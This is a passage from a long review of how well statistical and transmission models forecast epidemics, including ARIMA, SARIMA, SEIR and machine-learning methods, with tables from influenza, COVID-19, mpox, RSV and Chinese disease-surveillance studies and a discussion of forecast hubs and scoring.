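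Banholzer and colleagues also tested how well the models predicted surges, defined as weekly increases of more than 25%. All three statistical models did this better than the renewal models. Prophet did it best, despite having the worst average score. A health department that mainly wants warning of surges might therefore reasonably prefer a model that is less accurate on average.

The 2022 mpox outbreak allows a closer look at a single peak. In *Efficient sequential Bayesian inference for state-space epidemic models using ensemble data assimilation*, Temfack and Wyse (2025) fitted an SEIR model to daily US cases, letting the transmission rate vary from day to day and re-estimating it as new data arrived. They compared it with a plain autoregression fitted to the raw counts. The table shows each model's average daily error, in cases, over the next 14 days and the share of days on which the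 actual count fell inside the 95% forecast range.

| Forecast date | SEIR error | Autoregression error | SEIR range | Autoregression range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August | 230.6 | 204.2 | 43% | 57% |
| 18 August | 78.5 | 52.1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 September | 41.2 | 30.8 | 86% | 93% |
| 15 September | 25.4 | 41.2 | 100% | 79% |
| 29 September | 10.7 | 15.2 | 100% | 86% |
| 13 October | 7.8 | 18.3 | 100% | 79% |
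| 27 October | 5.2 | 7.5 | 100% | 86% |
| 10 November | 4.6 | 7.3 | 100% | 64% |
| 24 November | 3.9 | 5.9 | 93% | 57% |

Neither model predicted the turn in early August, but the autoregression had smaller errors then and for the following month. From mid-September, the SEIR model was better every time. Temfack and Wyse attribute the SEIR model's trouble with abrupt turning points mainly to the inertia of its dynamics, which makes it slow to follow a sudden change. They also cite the general difficulty of forecasting near a peak and their own decision to freeze the transmission rate at its last estimated value, which meant the forecasts could not extend a continuing change in behaviour.

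The autoregression may have done well near the peak because its forecasts moved back towards the average of the data used to fit it, and cases fall just after a peak. Once cases had dropped below that average, the forecasts would still move towards it and so be too high. This would explain both halves of the table, but readers can't check it from the published results because the study gives neither the order of the autoregression nor its fitted weights.

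*Machine Learning and ARIMA Model Averaging for Adaptive Public Health Forecasting* examined how quickly models recover after a peak or trough, using 190 weekly COVID-19 counts from Ontario from January 2020 to October 2023. It compared ARIMA with random forest and XGBoost, two machine-learning methods that combine many decision trees. The researchers identified peaks and troughs, then refitted each model after one, two, three and four further weeks of data. ARIMA's error fell fastest, while the tree-based methods changed more gradually. ARIMA therefore adapted quickly to turns that had already happened, which is much easier than forecasting them.

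### From ten days to a month ahead

Kandula and Shaman found that ARIMA's average error grew with the forecast horizon, from 18% of the observed rate at two weeks to 23% at three and 29% at four. ARIMA matched the best model in the FluSight Network at three weeks. It was noticeably less accurate than the best model at four weeks, but still beat most of the others.

The pattern is similar in forecasts of daily US COVID-19 deaths by Chowell, Dahal and colleagues (2022), in *An ensemble n-sub-epidemic modeling framework for short-term forecasting epidemic trajectories*. They proposed a model that treats an epidemic as the sum of up to two overlapping growth curves, or sub-epidemics. Each curve follows

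$$\frac{dC}{dt} = r\,C^{p}\left(1-\frac{C}{K}\right)$$

where $C$ is the cumulative number of deaths, $r$ sets the speed of growth, and $p$ lets early growth be slower than exponential. As $C$ approaches the final size $K$, the curve flattens out. The model can therefore forecast a peak, although it estimates $K$ from the shape of the curve and doesn't represent transmission or count susceptible people.

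Chowell and colleagues made forecasts on 98 weekly dates from April 2020 to February 2022, each using the previous 90 days of data. They compared sub-epidemic models with two ARIMA models whose orders were chosen by software, one fitted to raw deaths and the other to their logarithms. The table shows the ARIMA results and those of an ensemble that averages the four best-fitting sub-epidemic models. The last column gives the weighted interval score, for which lower is better.

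| Days ahead | Model | Mean absolute error | Outcomes inside 95% range | Weighted interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ensemble | 513 | 89% | 327 |
| 10 | ARIMA, raw | 467 | 43% | 380 |
| 10 | ARIMA, logs | 459 | 42% | 365 |
| 20 | Ensemble | 539 | 89% | 347 |
| 20 | ARIMA, raw | 529 | 55% | 405 |
| 20 | ARIMA, logs | 536 | 51% | 422 |
| 30 | Ensemble | 580 | 88% | 378 |
| 30 | ARIMA, raw | 592 | 60% | 439 |
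| 30 | ARIMA, logs | 622 | 58% | 767 |

Chowell and colleagues concluded that their models substantially outperformed ARIMA, which was true on the weighted interval score. But both ARIMA models' point forecasts were about 10% more accurate at ten days, about as accurate at twenty, and slightly less accurate at thirty. The ensemble also had the advantage of averaging four models. The top-ranked sub-epidemic model on its own had a mean absolute error of 614 at thirty days, worse than the 592 for ARIMA on raw deaths.

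In the Ontario study, which forecast one to six weeks ahead, ARIMA's error again rose more steeply with the horizon than that of the tree-based methods. The size of this difference is hard to judge because the researchers rescaled the errors within each of three periods, setting the best result to 0 and the worst to 1, and give no table of the original errors. Errors ranging from 20% to 30% in one period would look the same as errors ranging from 20% to 200% in another.

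The tree-based methods also limit how high a forecast can go. A random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so if it predicts counts directly, it can't forecast a count higher than any in that data. This prevents extreme overestimates at long horizons but would be a serious handicap in a record-breaking wave. Percentage errors also favor low forecasts, because a forecast that is too low can be off by at most 100%, while one that is too high has no such limit.

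### Ranges that are too narrow

The 95% prediction intervals of the ARIMA models in Chowell and colleagues contained only 42% to 60% of the outcomes. Coverage was higher for 30-day forecasts than for 10-day forecasts, although longer forecasts are harder.

Smoothing may be the reason. Daily death counts rise and fall with the weekly reporting cycle, so Chowell and colleagues fitted models to a seven-day moving average, but they scored the forecasts against the unsmoothed counts. If they also smoothed the data for ARIMA, its day-to-day errors would have looked very small, and its forecast ranges would have been too narrow to cover the weekly swings. The ranges would have covered more of those swings as they widened with the horizon. Fitting a seasonal term with a seven-day period to the unsmoothed data might have avoided much of the problem.

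The weighted interval score of ARIMA on logs nearly doubled between twenty-day and thirty-day forecasts, from 422 to 767, while its mean absolute error rose by only 16%. Extremely wide ranges on a few dates could explain this, because a moderately wide range for the logarithm becomes enormous when converted back to deaths. The date-by-date results at thirty days support this explanation. The ensemble scored better than ARIMA on logs on 66% of the dates and better than ARIMA on raw deaths on 69%, so ARIMA on logs beat the ensemble slightly more often than ARIMA on raw deaths did, even though its average score was far worse.

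Banholzer and colleagues also found that SARIMA's forecast ranges for COVID-19 cases were too narrow, at both the 50% and the 95% level. The ranges from EpiEstim, one of the two renewal models, were too narrow as well. EpiEstim treats new cases as a Poisson variable, whose variance equals the expected count, so when 10,000 cases are expected, chance alone adds a standard deviation of only 100. EpiNow2 allows for more variation, and its ranges were somewhat too wide. Overly narrow ranges are therefore a weakness of these ARIMA models, but representing transmission isn't enough to prevent them.

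### How the choice of score can reverse a result

Which model forecast mpox better depends on how the errors are averaged. The SEIR model had the smaller error on six of the nine dates, but its average error was larger, at 45.3 cases a day compared with 42.5 for the autoregression, because the August forecasts dominate the total. By the geometric mean of the ratio between the two models' errors on each date, the autoregression's error was about 26% larger. A hospital that needed beds in August would care about the error in cases, while someone choosing a model for the whole outbreak might prefer the ratio.

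Banholzer and colleagues scored forecasts on the log scale, which reduces the influence of extreme overshoots. A score in raw cases would have given more weight to the January 2021 peak, which SARIMA missed even one week ahead. SARIMA might then not have tied with the renewal models, although most of those models overshot the peak too.

In Kandula and Shaman, the ranking of regions also depends on the measure used. Region 6 had one of ARIMA's lowest percentage errors, 18%, but its worst log score, −1.22. Region 10 had the highest percentage error, 39%, but a better than average log score, −0.66. The log score's half-point margin probably explains this. When the true rate is 1%, a forecast that is wrong by 39% misses by only 0.39 points and still counts as correct. When the true rate is 5%, an 18% error misses by 0.9 points. Kandula and Shaman acknowledge that a fixed margin doesn't treat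 regions and seasons equally, but they kept it to match the CDC's rules. ARIMA's standing against the other models did not depend on this choice, since their methods still ranked well with margins of 0.2, 0.7 and 1 point.

### Refitting and the use of old data

The good results all came from models that were refitted as new data arrived. Each week, Kandula and Shaman refitted ARIMA to all the data since 2010, Chowell and colleagues refitted it to the last 90 days, and Banholzer and colleagues refitted SARIMA to the last 56 days. The weights were fixed within each forecast but could change from week to week. These comparisons therefore test a procedure that can partly recover from a structural break, and they don't contradict the argument that a single set of weights can't describe a whole epidemic.

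It is less clear how much past data to use. The Ontario study trained ARIMA and XGBoost on data since early 2020, since March 2021 and since March 2022. Both methods were most accurate with the shortest history. This is plausible because rules, testing and immunity were different earlier in the pandemic, but the comparison used only one two-week forecast at the end of the series, so an unusual fortnight could have produced the result.

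The evidence from influenza does not clearly support either side. Kandula and Shaman expected their forecasts to improve as the record grew from two seasons to six. The first season had the worst scores, but they found no steady improvement after that. The influenza seasons they studied probably resembled each other more than the phases of COVID-19 did, so old data would have done less harm.

### What hindsight can hide

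Four of the six studies used some information that a forecaster at the time would have lacked. Banholzer and colleagues used case counts as they stood on 1 January 2022, more than nine months after their last forecast. The Ontario researchers downloaded their series in 2024. Temfack and Wyse acknowledge that their results may be optimistic because they ignored revisions and reporting delays. Corrections to the latest count can change a growth forecast substantially, as in the earlier example of the town.

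The smoothing in Chowell and colleagues raises a similar doubt. Their seven-day average is centred, so each smoothed value also uses the three days on either side. On the last day before a forecast, the next three days haven't happened yet, and they don't explain whether they shortened the window there or used later data. Using later data would have helped every model fitted to the smoothed series, especially in the ten-day forecasts.

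Kandula and Shaman avoided this problem by basing each forecast only on the version of the data available on the forecast date. But they had seen all five seasons before choosing their three methods, as in almost any retrospective study. Banholzer and colleagues tried several variants of each model and compared only the variants that had scored best on the test data. The choice made only a marginal difference.

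Hindsight also affects which dates go into a comparison. The Ontario researchers measured how fast models adapted after real peaks and troughs, identified from the finished curve. A forecaster who sees cases dip for a week doesn't know whether the outbreak has peaked or some reports are late. A model that responds quickly will be right if the outbreak has peaked and wrong if reports are late, but only real turning points counted towards ARIMA's good result. Temfack and Wyse began their forecasts on 4 August, when the mpox outbreak was about to turn, so their table contains no forecasts from the months of growth, when an autoregression that returns to its mean should do worst.

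Kandula and Shaman did not evaluate the weeks around the peak separately from the quiet weeks at either end of the season. Forecasts can easily fall within half a percentage point of the true rate when rates are low and steady. ARIMA could therefore have high average accuracy but forecast poorly during the few weeks that matter most to hospitals. Kandula and Shaman suggest evaluating accuracy by phase in future work and warn that their models may make larger errors in unusual seasons.

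The most surprising omission is that none of the six studies reports a score for a naive baseline that repeats last week's count. The simplest comparison model in Kandula and Shaman was an average of past seasons, which is much easier to beat than the naive baseline at short horizons. Without a score for the naive baseline, SARIMA's tie with the renewal models could mean that both forecast COVID-19 well or that neither did much better than that baseline.

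## What happened when COVID-19 broke the usual seasons

From early 2020, school closures, masks and travel bans changed the way many familiar diseases spread, and fear of infection kept people away from doctors. Models fitted to data from earlier years did not include these changes. The disruption therefore created a natural experiment in seasonal forecasting, in which the models' forecasts can be compared with what happened.

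*Trends in US Pediatric Hospital Admissions in 2020* compared monthly admissions for a range of conditions with forecasts from time-series models. From July to December 2019, 70 of 72 monthly figures fell inside the forecasts' 95% ranges. Average errors for individual conditions were between 3% and 21% in that period, then jumped to between 8.5% and 1,112% from January to June 2020. Births stayed inside their forecast range throughout, as expected, since nearly all of those pregnancies began before the pandemic.

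### Influenza-like illness in 2021 and 2022

One team tested whether methods that had worked well for forecasting influenza before the pandemic still did so during it. Every week from 7 February 2021 to 22 May 2022, they forecast the percentage of outpatient visits that would be for influenza-like illness one to four weeks ahead, for the whole US and 49 states. The models were two automatically chosen ARIMA models (one with limits on the orders), a SARIMA model, exponential smoothing with and without a seasonal pattern, and an autoregressive neural network.

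Every week, the team refitted each model to two training records, a long one starting in October 2010 and a short one starting in January 2020. Across 68 dates, 50 places, four horizons and both records, each model had 27,200 retrospective forecasts to attempt. The team divided each weighted interval score by the naive baseline's score, which the six earlier studies had not done.

At the national level, exponential smoothing scored best and the ARIMA models worst, whether the models were trained on the short record or the longer one. The neural network had been marginally more accurate than ARIMA before the pandemic, but its performance became erratic. When trained on the short record, it ranked near the top for almost a quarter of the forecasts and near the bottom for many others. At the state level, exponential smoothing trained on the short record ranked in the top half about three quarters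 of the time, more often than any other model.

ARIMA's last-place ranking should be interpreted cautiously. The national result is based on 272 forecasts for each combination of model and training record, all for overlapping parts of a single curve. At the state level, the models trained on the long record differed little.

Simple exponential smoothing is equivalent to an ARIMA(0,1,1) model. The ARIMA software could have chosen that model, but it picks the orders that best fit past data after a penalty for complexity. Part of ARIMA's disadvantage may therefore come from how the software chose the orders rather than from the use of fixed linear weights. The comparison can't show whether this is true, because the smoothing family also includes models with trends and seasons.

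The series had also changed, because many COVID-19 patients had the symptoms that count as influenza-like illness. A model trained on data from 2010 onwards mostly reflected the seasonal pattern of a different mix of diseases.

### SARIMA as a world without COVID-19

Many epidemiologists also ran SARIMA models forward from pre-2020 data to estimate how much disease there would have been without the pandemic, and so how much the restrictions had prevented. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on the Incidence of Notifiable Infectious Diseases*, fitted models to China's monthly figures for 2013 to 2019 and projected them through 2021. Reported incidence was below the projection in all 24 months, by an average of 30% in 2020 and 17% in 2021.

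In an ordinary test, a 30% miss would count against the model. Here the forecast is for a 2020 that never happened, so the actual 2020 can't prove it wrong. The gap has three parts:

$$\text{observed} - \text{forecast} = \text{effect on infections} + \text{change in reporting} + \text{error the model would have made anyway}$$

Attributing the whole gap to the restrictions assumes that the last two parts are small and that nothing else changed infections at the same time.

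Only forecasts for years before the pandemic can show how large the model's usual error is. When Liu and colleagues trained the model on 2013–2018 and forecast 2019, the average error was 7.5%, a quarter of the gap between the reported and predicted figures in 2020. This is reasonably good evidence of a real drop. The evidence is weaker for 2021, because that forecast reached two years beyond the data and the check covered only one. Their significance test also compares the reported and predicted figures as two sets of numbers, so it ignores the uncertainty in the forecasts.

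Chinese law sorts notifiable diseases into classes A, B and C, with the most dangerous in A. The model for all diseases together was an ARIMA(1,0,0)(1,1,0) with a twelve-month season. Apart from any constant term, its forecast for a month in 2020 depends only on the same month in 2018 and 2019 once the influence of the latest month has faded. A simple comparison with 2019 should therefore give almost the same result as the model, and the annual incidence rates confirm this.

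| Diseases | Below SARIMA, 2020 | Below 2019 level, 2020 | Below SARIMA, 2021 | Below 2019 level, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three classes | 30.1% | 30.3% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Classes A and B | 16.4% | 15.1% | 13.6% | 12.0% |
| Class C | 43.4% | 45.6% | 19.4% | 22.9% |

The estimate therefore depends little on the details of the model and heavily on whether the last years before the pandemic were typical. Liu and colleagues left out influenza because of a widespread outbreak in December 2019. Li, Rui and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal shifts in 24 notifiable infectious diseases in China*, dropped 2019 from their rubella data because of an outbreak that spring. Both decisions are sensible, but they rely on the analyst's judgment of what was normal before the pandemic.

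Underreporting is harder to rule out. Li and colleagues cite a 26% fall in outpatient visits in China from February to June 2020, and when people with a mild illness don't see a doctor, recorded cases can fall even if just as many people catch it. Liu and colleagues reply that incidence was still low in 2021, when fear of clinics had eased. This is a fair point, but the gap between forecast and reported incidence was smaller in 2021, which would also be expected if missing reports explained part of the 2020 drop.

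Li and colleagues forecast 24 diseases to the end of 2023, choosing the most accurate of six kinds of model for each. SARIMA was the most accurate for eight diseases, and a hybrid that included it was the most accurate for another eight. The gaps between forecast and reported cases had at most a moderate correlation with the strictness of the restrictions, which suggests that the gaps don't simply measure the restrictions' effect. Only malaria reached a moderate correlation (0.42). For pertussis, or whooping cough, it was at most 0.08, which Li and colleagues attribute to the strong seasonality of the gap itself. Brucellosis, which people catch from livestock, rose during the restrictions, and they attribute this mainly to larger sheep herds and poor animal vaccination.

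*Influence of the Enterovirus 71 Vaccine and the COVID-19 Pandemic* also used this subtraction to estimate the effect of a new vaccine on hand, foot and mouth disease in Yunnan province. It compared actual cases in 2017 and 2018 with an ARIMA forecast and attributed the difference to the vaccine. Cases were below the forecast until April 2018, in some months by more than half, and then rose above it. The early gap was probably real, because an earlier two-year forecast had been off by only 19% on average, with every month inside the 95% range. But the model could not show whether the vaccine caused the gap or why it closed.

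### Forecast errors in Ziyang County

In Ziyang, a county in Shaanxi province, health officials wanted to know whether automatically fitted SARIMA models were good enough for routine use. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in epidemics pertaining to notifiable infectious diseases in China*, trained models on monthly cases up to December 2021. They then forecast 2022 and 2023, both all 24 months at once and one month at a time as new counts came in. The training data already included two pandemic years, so the forecasts were meant to match the actual case counts.

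| Disease and training period | Mean error, all at once | Mean error, month by month | Months inside 95% range | Average width of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis, 2013–2021 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 100% | 69 |
| Hand, foot and mouth, 2013–2021 | 22.6 | 18.7 | 100% | 515 |
| Influenza, 2013–2021 | 129.8 | 155.9 | 63% | 196 |
| Influenza, 2018–2021 | 127.2 | 145.8 | 92% | 882 |

The errors and widths are in cases a month. The all-at-once forecasts had percentage errors of 34% for tuberculosis, 321% for hand, foot and mouth disease, and 553% for influenza with the longer training period. Months with very few cases inflate such percentages, but the influenza forecasts also had a negative $r^2$, so they were less accurate than a constant forecast.

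New data made the influenza forecasts worse. Cases rebounded sharply in 2023 after China lifted its restrictions, and the forecasts probably worsened because a differenced model carries a sudden rise into the next month's forecast, when the wave may already be over. Xu and colleagues do not test this explanation. They attribute the errors to relaxed controls, changed behaviour and greater susceptibility after years of little exposure. Wider use of rapid tests after 2020 may also have raised the counts.

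Training only on data from 2018–2021 hardly changed the average error. It raised the share of months in which the case count fell inside the forecast range from 63% to 92%, but only because the range became four and a half times as wide. The model for hand, foot and mouth disease, which had many months without a case, forecast negative case counts.

### Bronchiolitis in August 2021

Bronchiolitis is a lung infection of children under two, caused mostly by respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), and in the United States it normally peaks between December and February. In *Admissions for Bronchiolitis at Children’s Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Remien, Amarin and colleagues (2023) used ten seasons of admissions to 41 children's hospitals, ending in June 2020, to forecast the next three years. Their forecast was a weighted average of an ARIMA model (51%) and a neural network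 (49%), both built on the assumption of a consistent yearly cycle.

| Period | Forecast admissions | 95% range | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 to June 2021 | 35,418 | 16,537–55,799 | 9,030 |
| August 2021 | 943 | 0–2,491 | 5,036 |
| November 2022 | 5,268 | 3,425–7,419 | 10,120 |

The forecast was about four times too high for the first season, but less than a fifth of the true figure for August 2021. Remien and colleagues think distancing had left more young children without immunity. The patients' ages fit this explanation. In 2022–23, admissions of one-year-olds were 2.2 times their pre-pandemic level, a larger increase than among younger babies.

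If that is right, a missed season makes the next epidemic larger, but a seasonally differenced model lowers its forecast after an empty year. A linear rule can predict more cases after a period with few, as the LASSO model for measles did, but a typical SARIMA model does not.

Remien and colleagues never updated their forecast, so their figures don't show how well a model refitted every month would have performed. Such a model would presumably have predicted part of the summer 2021 rise from the months just before it. But it would then have based its forecast for each season on the unusual one before. For August 2022, a model that repeats the previous year would have started from 5,036 admissions, but the 2022 peak came in November.

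The transmission model in *Estimation of the Timing and Intensity of Reemergence of Respiratory Syncytial Virus* did predict an epidemic outside the usual season. It simulated RSV in a population of 19.45 million and predicted that hospital admissions in New York would rise in the spring and summer of 2021 if travellers reintroduced the virus. Admissions did rise, but they peaked in August in the 41 hospitals, whereas the model predicted a peak in April. The predicted size of the epidemic depended on how many infections came from elsewhere, which was unknown. The model also predicted that timing and intensity would return to normal a year after an early winter epidemic, but the 2022–23 season was early and 75% above the usual total.

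### When the forecasts became usable again

Forecasts based on the old seasons became accurate again when the diseases returned to their old timing, which took months to years. At one London children's hospital, *Machine learning forecasting for COVID-19 pandemic-associated effects on paediatric respiratory infections* found that RSV diagnoses were above the forecast just after restrictions ended but back in the expected range by 28 February 2022. US bronchiolitis admissions returned to the forecast's 95% range in December 2022, but this overstates the recovery because the wave had peaked early and was falling just as the forecast reached its usual winter high. In Malaysia, according to *Epidemiology and seasonality of respiratory syncytial virus among hospitalized pediatric patients*, RSV peaked in May and June in 2022 and between January and March in 2023, and didn't return to its usual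 July–September season until 2024.

Two related series can even recover at different times in the same winter. *Using machine learning to forecast peak health care service demand in real-time* describes a pilot in England in 2022–23. On 26 November, the pilot correctly forecast that emergency visits for bronchiolitis would peak three days later, though it overestimated the peak by 9%. On the same day, it wrongly forecast that calls to the NHS telephone line about coughs in young children had already peaked. Those calls later reached a record 39% above the previous highest winter peak, a level absent from the training data.

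For some bacterial diseases, pre-pandemic levels were still a poor guide years later. *Epidemiological Characteristics and Trends of Scarlet Fever in Zhejiang Province of China* reports incidence 77% below an ARIMA forecast in 2020 and still 54% below it in 2022. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiological and clinical characteristics of children with pertussis*, trained an ARIMA model on pertussis cases in Sichuan province from 2016 to 2019, and its forecast for 2023 was far too high. In 2024, however, China recorded 494,321 pertussis cases, 2.9 times as many as in the previous ten years combined. Some of that increase may be due to better diagnosis and waning vaccine protection rather than a delayed effect of the restrictions.

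### What to do with the data from 2020 to 2022

Analysts have not settled on one way to treat the pandemic years. Those estimating how a disease would have spread without COVID-19 still end their training data in December 2019. *Temporal trends in reported vector-borne diseases in China* (2026) fitted SARIMA models to data from 2015–2019 and used them to forecast through the end of 2023. The four-year forecast therefore relies on five years of data, and the longer the forecast, the harder it is to distinguish the pandemic's effect from ordinary drift.

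Other studies leave the abnormal seasons out of the evaluation. *Neural network models for influenza forecasting with associated uncertainty* tested its models on the four seasons from 2015/16 to 2018/19 and skipped the next two because there was so little influenza and the CDC's estimates had become less reliable. This makes the comparison of methods in normal years cleaner, but it does not show how the methods perform when the usual seasonal pattern breaks down.

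A third option is to keep all the data, including the disrupted seasons. *Epidemiology of respiratory syncytial virus in a large pediatric hospital* fitted a SARIMA model to weekly infections in Rome from 2018 to 2022, a period that included a season in which RSV was almost absent and the early, larger season that followed. Its forecasts for 2023 had an average error of 33%, which the paper describes as reasonable. With only five years of data, two of them highly unusual, the seasonal weights must have been quite uncertain.

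Starting the record in 2020 has the opposite weakness, because it leaves little more than one or two abnormal cycles for fitting a model with yearly terms. It worked well for exponential smoothing of influenza-like illness, which needs only recent weeks. *A stacked ensemble model with NNLS-based weighting for influenza forecasting* (2026) reports that staff shortages and interrupted surveillance made the counts from 2020 to 2022 less comparable with those of other years, so even a correct model of transmission would give misleading results when fitted to them.

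In 2021–22, FluSight changed the series it forecast from the percentage of visits for influenza-like illness to hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed influenza, which COVID-19 does not inflate. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* notes that the new reporting system had little past data for training models. Reporting these admissions became mandatory only on 2 February 2022, while influenza was rising, and this requirement increased the number of reported admissions.

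Software can also treat the pandemic months as missing data. A seasonally differenced model then bases its forecasts on the last ordinary year instead of a winter with few infections. This suits a disease that has returned to its old seasonal pattern. It would not have helped with bronchiolitis in August 2021, when the lack of infections the previous winter was the best warning of the coming surge.

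## The record of real-time forecasting

In almost all the comparisons so far, researchers knew how the epidemic had gone before they chose their models. Forecast hubs collect forecasts before the outcome is known. They have also scored most entries against a simple baseline, which most of the retrospective studies of influenza and COVID-19 did not do.

### How a forecast hub works

A forecasting hub collects forecasts from many teams every week, all for the same quantities, places and dates, before anyone knows the outcome. In the early 2010s, according to *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, most influenza forecasters published their results months or years late and used different targets and error measures, so nobody could compare them during a season. The CDC started FluSight in 2013–14 to change this. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub followed in April 2020. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast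 Hub dataset* reports that it had collected over 92 million predictions from 110 models by May 2022.

CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* describes a typical season. Each week, teams forecast hospital admissions with influenza in every state for the current week and the next three. The CDC adds the naive baseline, with a range around it, and an ensemble that takes the median of the teams' forecasts. If five teams predict 200, 240, 250, 300 and 900 admissions, the ensemble predicts 250, and it would still predict 250 if the highest forecast were 9,000. A model's relative score is its weighted interval score divided by the baseline's.

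Teams have to forecast from the counts as first reported. Reich, Brooks and colleagues (2019), in *A collaborative multiyear, multimodel assessment of seasonal influenza forecasting*, measured how much this reduces forecast accuracy. The CDC eventually revised about 10% of its first figures for influenza-like illness by more than half a percentage point. The share was over 51% in one region and less than 1% in another. When the first figure was 2.5 to 3.5 points too low, the probability that four leading models gave to the correct outcome fell by 0.29 on average. That is a large drop, since even good models gave the correct outcome a probability of only about 0.5 one week ahead.

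Revisions can even change the recorded start of a season. In the region that includes New York, data from early 2016 showed the season starting in week 2 of that year. One revision moved the start back to week 51 of 2015, and a later one moved it forward to week 4 of 2016. Revisions remain a problem. When Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, reran one of its autoregressive influenza models for 2024–25 with corrected data, the error fell by about 20%.

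Hubs are less useful for explaining why a model did well. Teams change their models during a season, skip weeks and describe their methods in a few lines. A team's rank therefore reflects its whole procedure, including any manual adjustments, and is only indirect evidence about ARIMA as a method.

### Seven influenza seasons

Reich and colleagues compared 22 models from five institutions over the seven US influenza seasons from 2010–11 to 2016–17. The teams began working together only in early 2017, so although they call the forecasts real-time, they presumably computed most of them afterwards from the data available on each date, as Kandula and Shaman did. In 2017–18 the teams forecast live, and their combined forecast beat all 21 of its component models on average, according to *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza in the U.S.*

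The baseline was the average of past seasons. Of the 22 models, 15 beat it in at least six of the seven seasons when forecasting one week ahead, but only 7 did when forecasting four weeks ahead. The data were about two weeks old when the teams made their forecasts, so the "one-week" and "two-week" forecasts estimated what had already happened or was happening.

Two of the models were SARIMA. The one with seasonal differencing ranked 6th of 22 overall, and the one without it ranked 10th. The 6th-ranked model used no outside data, but it finished above five of the seven models based on transmission, and six of those seven did use outside data. For national forecasts one to four weeks ahead, it had the highest score of all 22 models, 0.53. The score is the typical probability a model gave to values within half a percentage point of the true one. In Region 6, the hardest region to forecast, it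 scored only 0.19, compared with 0.32 for the best transmission model overall at these horizons.

Reich and colleagues also compared the three best statistical models, including the better SARIMA model, with the three best transmission models:

| Target | Statistical models | Transmission models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week ahead | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| 2 weeks ahead | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 3 weeks ahead | 0.35 | 0.34 |
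| 4 weeks ahead | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Height of the peak | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Week of the peak | 0.34 | 0.32 |

The transmission models did not lead in the last two rows, although the differences are small. They should have led there if representing transmission helped mainly near the peak. One possible reason they didn't is that a model of influenza transmission represents only part of what determines visits for influenza-like illness, which also depend on other viruses and on who goes to a doctor.

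The peak scores in the table include forecasts made after the peak, when the outcome was mostly known. Before the peak, only one of the 22 models gave the correct peak height an average probability above 0.3. That model, from Los Alamos, combined transmission equations with a statistical correction for their errors. One week before the peak, three models gave a probability of at least 0.3 to the correct peak week, to within one week. In the peak week, 14 models did. So most of the models identified the peak only as it arrived, whether or not they represented transmission.

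Seven seasons are also a small sample, because influenza tends to rise and fall in all regions together. Reich and colleagues warn against applying their results to a pandemic.

### COVID-19 forecasts against last week's count

Many COVID-19 forecasts were less accurate than assuming that case counts would stay the same. Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, scored 51 models on their four-week forecasts of US cases from July 2020 to January 2022. About two-thirds of the models failed to beat a baseline that repeated the latest count, and about one-third failed to beat one that continued the latest trend in a straight line.

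The abstract of the 2022 preprint has these two shares the wrong way round. The flat forecast had an average error of 48% and the straight line 54%, so any model that beat the flat forecast also beat the straight line, and more models must have failed against the flat forecast. The published shares are also approximate. In the preprint's chart, Chharia and colleagues show 29 of the 51 models (57%) doing worse than the flat forecast and 22 (43%) doing worse than the straight line.

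Time-series models had mixed results. MUNI-ARIMA, from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, ranked 16th of the 51 entries and beat the flat forecast. The same team's vector autoregression, which forecasts several series together, ranked between the two baselines. Two other entries whose names suggest they were time-series models, SigSci-TS and IBF-TimeSeries, ranked below both baselines.

The number of successful models depended heavily on how the epidemic was behaving:

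| Period | Error of the flat forecast | Models that beat both baselines |
|---|---|---|
| July–August 2020 | 31% | 4 |
| September 2020 to mid-February 2021 | 37% | 13 |
| Mid-February to late July 2021 | 74% | 32 |
| Late July 2021 to mid-January 2022 | 47% | 17 |

The worse the flat forecast did, the more models beat it. Fewer models took part in the first period, which explains some of the pattern, but beating the baseline is clearly easier at some times than at others. The overall ranking has a related flaw, because the top-ranked model had an error of only 5% but its forecasts ended after the second period and never covered a turning point.

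Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, reached a similar conclusion using the weighted interval score. They evaluated 9.7 million forecasts made one to four weeks ahead. Only 7 of 22 teams beat the flat baseline for states, while 11 beat it nationally.

Deaths were easier to forecast than cases. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) reports that 18 of 28 models beat the flat baseline. Of the 28, 24 used case counts, which rise and fall before deaths do. Case forecasters had no equally good early signal. An ARIMA model fitted only to deaths would lack the information in case counts, however complex the model was.

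Cramer and colleagues also found that the models' errors were about 76% higher at four weeks than at one. But 19 models beat the baseline at four weeks and only 11 at one week, whereas for influenza the number that beat the baseline had fallen with the horizon. The patterns differ because the baselines were different. Cramer and colleagues' baseline used last week's count, which becomes less accurate as a forecast the further ahead it is applied. The influenza baseline was an average of past seasons, which is no less accurate four weeks ahead than one.

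### Accuracy while cases rise, peak and fall

Lopez and colleagues used estimated reproduction numbers to classify each week in each state as rising, peak, falling or low. After adjusting for the number of cases, they found that most models did worst in rising weeks and second worst in falling weeks. The forecasts were generally too low while cases rose and too high while cases fell. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the forecasts' 95% ranges.

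Teams forecast a clear rise more often for weeks that turned out to be peaks than for weeks in which cases were still rising. Even so, most teams' forecasts for peak weeks were too low, presumably because the teams had made some of them weeks earlier and underestimated the climb to the peak.

Late data do not seem to be the main cause. When Lopez and colleagues left out weeks whose counts were later revised, the results were essentially the same. Omitted drivers, such as changes in behaviour, are a more likely explanation, since only three of the 26 models they examined assumed that behaviour would change during the forecast period. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021 because they had repeatedly failed during surges. In the last set, the reported counts were outside the 95% prediction interval in most places at every horizon.

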